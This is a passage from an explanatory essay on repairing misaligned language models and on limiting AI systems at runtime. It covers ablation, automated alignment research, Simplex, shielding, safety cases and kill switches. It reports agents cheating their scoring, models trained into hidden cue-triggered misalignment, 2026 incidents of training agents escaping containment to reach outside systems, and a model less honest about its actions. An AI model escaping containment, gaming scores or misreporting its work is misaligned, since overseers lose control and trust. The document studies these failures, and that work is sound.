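Helena Casademunt and five colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers on the insecure-code task without worse performance on the training task. But the repair can also remove what the training was meant to teach, as it did in Nadaf's experiment. Ablation can remove the unwanted behaviour and preserve the intended learning only if the model can learn the task without the ablated concept.

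*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares these methods with a newer one that trains a small add-on to have the unwanted trait, attaches it while the model learns the task, and then discards it. Across nine experiments, the newer method gave a better balance between suppressing the trait and preserving what the model was meant to learn than inoculation prompting, preventative steering or concept ablation did. It also works for traits that no prompt can bring out. The average results had wide margins of error, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

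### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Testing repairs takes researchers a lot of time, so it is an obvious job for AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned ten known problems, including flattery, deception, invented facts and reward hacking, to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the result. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74 per cent of their methods used text that the small model had written.

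Each problem had three to five tests. For every test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 5 per cent on another scores 20 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 42.5 per cent, and a method that makes no improvement on one of the tests scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

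For each of the ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the problem in conversations with an automated auditor. However, in two runs on flattery with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap.

#### The comparison with human researchers

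Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average it took them 6.4 hours to do so.

This result does not show that the agents are better researchers, because they could test an idea, see it fail and try again, and the human researchers could not. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, so part of its advantage is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and only noise separated their scores, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1 for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not call the result a direct comparison. It does support the claim that agents can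 search through many plausible repairs cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, when they can use a reliable score to identify the ones that work.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help either. But the agents with and without one had all read the same survey of human research, so the experiment tested only whether a person needs to choose the starting point.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The result provides little evidence about problems outside the ten.

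A monitor also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the test format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a reported method. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

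### Does a repair remove the behaviour or hide it?

Developers repair the symptoms they know about and then test for them. Critics object that the model may keep the behaviour in situations the tests leave out. This can happen even when the model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose a model's tendency to do harm is s for ordinary requests and s + k for requests that contain some cue, such as code. If every bad example contains the cue and has a target of 1, while every good example lacks it and has a target of 0, the only perfect fit is s = 0 and k = 1. Tests without the cue will show no harmful tendency, and adding more good examples without the cue will not change k.

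Training can leave a model well behaved in ordinary conversation but misaligned in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when the instructions resembled a programming task. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, safety training on chat-like requests eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

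Repairing one behaviour can also make another worse. When Tang and colleagues steered the larger Qwen model against flattery, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one safety test but did not change on another. Chen and colleagues expected such trade-offs in their trial on Claude, and rejected any training data that made one of the ten problems significantly worse.

There is also good evidence that repairs do more than hide problems. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 per cent of questions with the programming cue, though that was about ten times its rate without the cue. (Fast recovery can also mislead, because differences in the length of the examples may produce it.) The automated researchers' methods reduced problems in tests that nobody had used to develop the methods.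 Using a variety of tests seems to matter, because agents that optimised for a single test did not find methods that worked on others.

Despite this objection, Dubiński and colleagues themselves think repairs may be worth using. But a clean result is weak evidence that a repair has worked unless the tests include cues from the suspect data. Developers who know the cue can also add good examples that contain it, which breaks its link with the bad behaviour, just as records from a second hospital exposed a misleading marker. Data attribution may help them find the cue.

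Automated repair work still depends on known symptoms. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose problems with established tests partly to avoid this problem. If nobody has described a failure, there is no test for it, and their agents would have no score to improve.

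## Limiting the damage of behaviour nobody foresaw

Developers can repair a behaviour only after someone has noticed it, but they can limit what a system does without predicting its behaviour. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives a medical example. After major surgery, some patients press a button on a pump to give themselves painkillers, which could kill them in an overdose. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button safely, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. If each press delivers 1 milligram and the button then stops working for six minutes, the patient gets at most 10 milligrams an hour.

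### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance applies this idea to software. A monitor checks a complex component while it runs, and a simpler, verified component takes over when the complex one nears a limit.

Sha explains the principle with sorting. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is simple enough to prove correct, but it may need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. A fast program might need only 20 million, but suppose nobody can prove it correct. A small verified program can let the fast one rearrange the items without adding, deleting or altering any, and then check that each neighbouring pair is in order, which takes 999,999 comparisons. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, even if a neural network or a person did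 the fast sorting.

A command to a moving machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, checks where the command would lead. Its monitor rejects any command that could take the machine to a state from which the simple controller cannot recover, and accepts all others. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

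Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle, and the simple controller can only brake. If the brakes need τ seconds to take hold and then reduce the speed by a metres per second every second, a vehicle travelling at speed v needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/2a

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 and a = 5, that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. But the monitor cannot wait until only 50 metres of free road are left. If it checks the road every 0.1 seconds, and the engine can add at most 3 metres per second every second, the vehicle could travel another 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes once there are less than 53.4 metres of free road. At half the speed, the same calculation gives 16.8 metres.

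The calculation uses only the worst that the vehicle can do in a tenth of a second, so it does not depend on what the network has learned. It does depend on the condition of the road. On a wet road where a is 2.5, a vehicle that starts braking 53.4 metres from a wall will hit it at about 49 km/h. The rule also cannot protect a child who steps out ten metres ahead.

An aircraft cannot just stop in mid-air, so its simple controller must be able to fly it. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is much more complex than the secondary one, which uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747 and in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable.

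Besides the risk of shared mistakes, voting among several versions of a program has the drawback that it divides the developers' effort. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's finding that this can make a system either more or less reliable, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than diversity. A rough model shows why. Suppose a program of complexity C, on which developers spend effort E, fails during a mission with probability

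1 − e^(−C/E)

With complexity C = 1 and development effort E = 10, a single program fails 9.5 per cent of the time. If the developers divide the effort among three versions, each fails 26 per cent of the time, and a majority vote fails 17 per cent of the time even if the failures are independent. If they instead spend half the effort on a core with a fifth of the complexity, the core fails 3.9 per cent of the time.

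Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify in such a system. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the switch. The simple component must act in time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and reward makes many of its mistakes during training, so it needs safeguards then too. In a 2018 paper on safe reinforcement learning, Mohammed Alshiekh and five colleagues proposed a method called shielding. Engineers calculate the shield before training from a model of the environment and a precise statement of what must never happen.

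The calculation starts with all the states that do not break the rule, then removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within the remaining set.

For example, suppose a vehicle moves along a row of cells towards a wall, with d free cells ahead and a speed v between 0 and 3. At each step it can change its speed by one or leave it alone, and it then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. The state d = 0, v = 2 breaks no rule, but even if the vehicle brakes to a speed of 1, it will hit the wall. The first round removes this state, along with (0, 3) and (1, 3). The second round removes (2, 3), because the best the vehicle can do there is brake and end up at (0, 2). The states that remain satisfy

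d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

which is the stopping distance again. With four free cells and a speed of 2, the shield allows the vehicle to brake or keep its speed. It forbids acceleration, which would lead to (1, 3).

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. If it replaces the action, developers have to decide which action gets the reward. Suppose the learner chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and training credits the good result to acceleration. The learner may then come to rely on the shield and drive worse if someone removes it. Developers can avoid this by crediting the reward to the action the vehicle took, or by penalising the forbidden choice.

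### Limits that nobody can measure

Both methods need a limit that engineers can state and a monitor can measure. For a chatbot, the simple fallback is easy to build because it can be a fixed refusal, but deciding when to use it is difficult. Whether a sentence about medicine will harm someone depends on who reads it and what they do next, which no sensor measures. Developers therefore train another network to estimate harm, but the estimate is a proxy and can fail as other proxies do.

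In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue that future autonomous machines will have the same problem. For example, customers of a parking robot could reasonably ask whether it will notice a child left in the car, and what it will do then. Harel and colleagues think extra sensors and separate safety components will not be enough, because engineers have not thought of many of the conditions such machines will meet and have no good language to describe some of the others. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) adds that current safety engineering covers only deterministic systems in well-defined conditions, and usually relies on a human operator as the last resort.

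These objections show that no list of limits will be complete, but an incomplete list can still be useful. A parking robot that cannot move faster than 1.5 metres per second will collide with at most 1/44 of the energy it would have at 10 metres per second, whatever it failed to detect.

Developers can often limit an agent's actions even if they cannot define a harmful sentence. They can cap what it spends or give it a list of the only network addresses it may contact. In terms of Ashby's law, this reduces the variety that the controller has to deal with. Three American agencies recommended limits of this kind in October 2026, in ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that agents should have only the access their task requires, and that their network traffic should pass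 through a monitored gateway. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order tells agencies to use for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

### Supervising systems that organise themselves

Limiting each part of a system does not necessarily limit the whole. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes two ways a system made of verified parts can fail. Engineers may have proved that components A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another, but when all three run, C disturbs the exchange between A and B. Or everything the engineers proved may be true, but the system may lack a property they never thought to require. Rushby attributes both failures to ignorance and suspects that the word "emergence" adds little.

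Some of Rushby's remedies do not require engineers to know what will go wrong. Engineers can partition the system so that one part cannot write to another's memory or take over the processor. They can also monitor each part and treat it as failed if it breaks an assumption. But partitions inside a computer do not block physical connections. Rushby gives the example of Concorde, where debris from a burst tyre could damage a fuel tank.

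Organic Computing, a programme that the German Research Foundation funded from 2005 to 2011, developed a design for systems meant to organise themselves. An observer collects measurements from the whole system and summarises them in a short description of its state. A controller compares this description with the goals people have set and, if necessary, changes the parts' rules or surroundings. Otherwise the parts manage themselves, and they keep working if the observer and controller fail.

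Lifts, for example, tend to bunch together on busy days, although they aren't programmed to. A lift that is slightly late has more people to pick up, which delays it further, until the one behind catches up. Suppose each of four lifts takes four minutes to go up a building and back. If they are evenly spaced, one arrives every minute and people wait 30 seconds on average. If all four arrive together, the average wait is two minutes. A controller could separate them by making one skip a few floors.

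To detect such patterns without knowing them in advance, Moez Mnif and Christian Müller-Schloer proposed measuring how far a system's entropy has fallen. If pᵢ is the share of the lifts in zone i of the building, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 2 bits when each of the four zones has one lift and 0 when all four lifts are in one zone, so a fall in H means the system has become more ordered. H doesn't measure whether that order is good. It would be the same for four lifts waiting on the ground floor before the morning rush as for four that had bunched there by accident. Someone also has to decide what to measure, and patterns in anything else will go unnoticed.

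A central observer may also react too slowly. Lambert Spaanenburg's 2007 paper *Early detection of abnormal emergent behaviour* proposes that each part of an industrial network detect trouble itself, by training a small neural network to model its surroundings and treating correlated changes in that network's weights as a warning. If 10,000 weights each change by 0.001, the changes add up to 10 when they are all in the same direction, but only about 0.1 when their directions are random. The paper's only evidence is some initial experience in industrial automation. A harmless change in the surroundings could also cause correlated changes, and a network with frozen weights would give no warning of this kind.

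### Approving changes in advance

Regulators usually approve a product as it is on a particular day, which is a problem if the product keeps learning. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA published its final guidance for devices that use AI.

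A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays:

- The description of modifications says what will change. For example, the company may retrain the network on images from newer X-ray machines.
- The modification protocol says how the company will collect data, retrain the network, test it and install the update. It includes the pass marks, such as detecting at least 90 per cent of cases.
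- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The company cannot use the plan to release an update that misses a pass mark, makes a change the plan does not describe, or gives the device a new purpose, such as detecting tumours. Software may install updates automatically, but the company must still specify in advance what can change and how to test it. A device that learns freely from whatever data it receives will rarely meet these conditions.

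The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and programs for selecting job applicants. An unplanned change to such a system counts as a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. Providers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk of biased feedback loops.

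These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A change plan works rather like Simplex, with the previous version as the fallback and the pass mark as the switching rule. It can stop an update with an unforeseen fault only if the fault affects something the tests measure. For example, a retrained pneumonia network that relied more heavily on a hospital's marker could pass every test on images from that hospital.

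### Small releases and quick rollbacks

Some faults will get past any test before release, since even n clean tests leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n. Developers can still limit the number of people affected. Suppose the monitoring recognises each failure with probability q, failures occur at a rate of λ an hour, and the developers need T hours to withdraw the system once they have recognised one. The expected number of failures is then about

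1/q + λT

If monitoring recognises one failure in five, five will occur on average by the time the developers notice, however rare the failures are. If a full release produces 400 failures an hour and withdrawing it takes 24 hours, as the rollback of GPT-4o did, another 9,600 will occur during the withdrawal. Releasing the system to only 1 per cent of users would reduce the 9,600 to 96. Better monitoring would reduce the initial five, but in this example a smaller release prevents far more failures.

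IT Brief New Zealand describes a case from 2026 in which OpenAI gave a model to a limited number of its staff. The model could work for long periods, and OpenAI said the model had helped to disprove a conjecture in geometry. But its persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things users had not authorised. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's alignment over long tasks and rebuilt part of the monitoring before releasing it again with restrictions.

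### Safety cases

Tests, limits and monitoring each cover only part of the risk, so somebody has to judge whether they are enough together. One way to justify that judgement is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

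Much of the work in making such an argument is finding assumptions that could fail together. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1 training run in 100, its test environment fails to contain 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If these events are independent, an unnoticed escape occurs in 1 run in 100,000. But if a single wrong setting disables both the containment and the monitor in 1 run in 200, the risk rises to at least 1 in 20,000.

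### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached computer systems outside the company. OpenAI then paused some work with its most advanced models, including jobs that could run code or use the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 7 August it also paused internal work on a new model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. By then OpenAI had isolated its training jobs more strictly and built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

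*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these upgrades were not enough. On 20 September a model in training reached a public chatbot, although its environment was meant to give it only stored web pages. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

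NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were confused about whether it was supposed to, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

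Companies also delayed models that year for reasons other than incidents. Anthropic put off the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after ordinary internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further.

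#### The proposal of 28 September

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* while the second pause was still in force. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

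The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, which do not cover the use of a finished model. Under these guidelines, developers should check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, have their own models attack the test environment to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

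Other rules rely on people to review the safety case. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a "dissent report", in which someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior managers then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. The dissent report is the safeguard most likely to expose an unforeseen problem, because its author is looking for assumptions that the others missed. But all these people work for the company that wants to train the model.

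IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a rule that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time. This rule would not have helped in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued anyway. A safer rule would pause the run as soon as an alert is raised and require a decision to restart it.

#### A separate switch

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job from getting further output from a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job has an ID number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered a stop, the job gets no more output. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case.

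The design meets some of Sha's conditions better than the earlier arrangement did. Control Room does not rely on the research job to carry out a stop command, so a fault in the job's code cannot block the stop. If the service fails, the models stop too. This already applied to the most advanced research at the announcement, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests.

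Those 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. An agent that acts every two seconds can take about 17 more actions in 35 seconds, but 900 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August standard allowed for an alert. It could have taken 4,500 in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. Faster detection and decisions would therefore help more than reducing the 35 seconds to zero. The switch's performance in practice is also hard to judge. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the switch or how many stops were false alarms.

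OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the July incident showed the danger of relying on isolation alone. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment. The American agencies recommend using AI for such tests only where actions outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems.

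OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies having to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a threshold. InfoCom reports that the main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A company can compare this number with a threshold. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold.

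### What stopping a system cannot undo

Stopping a system prevents further actions by every copy the operator controls. If the operator has kept earlier weights, restoring them can also bring back the old behaviour. Neither step can recall a sent email, retrieve leaked data or stop a copy on someone else's computer. The American agencies therefore tell operators to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

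A careless shutdown can destroy evidence, so the agencies advise operators to preserve the weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. They also advise checking that the monitors, connection limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent. Stopping a system can also be dangerous. A delivery vehicle can usually brake safely, but if an autopilot switches off in flight, a pilot or another controller must take over at once.

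A model may also have influenced other models before it was stopped. IT之家 reports that OpenAI, in its September guidelines, therefore asks developers to keep track of every use of a model's output, such as writing training examples or grading answers, so that they can remove the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. If the misaligned model wrote training examples, developers can delete them and retrain any model that learned from them. Searching the examples for bad content would not be enough, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text that looks harmless. If the misaligned model graded answers, its influence is in the weights of the models trained on those grades, and the surest remedy is to go back to versions saved before the grading began.
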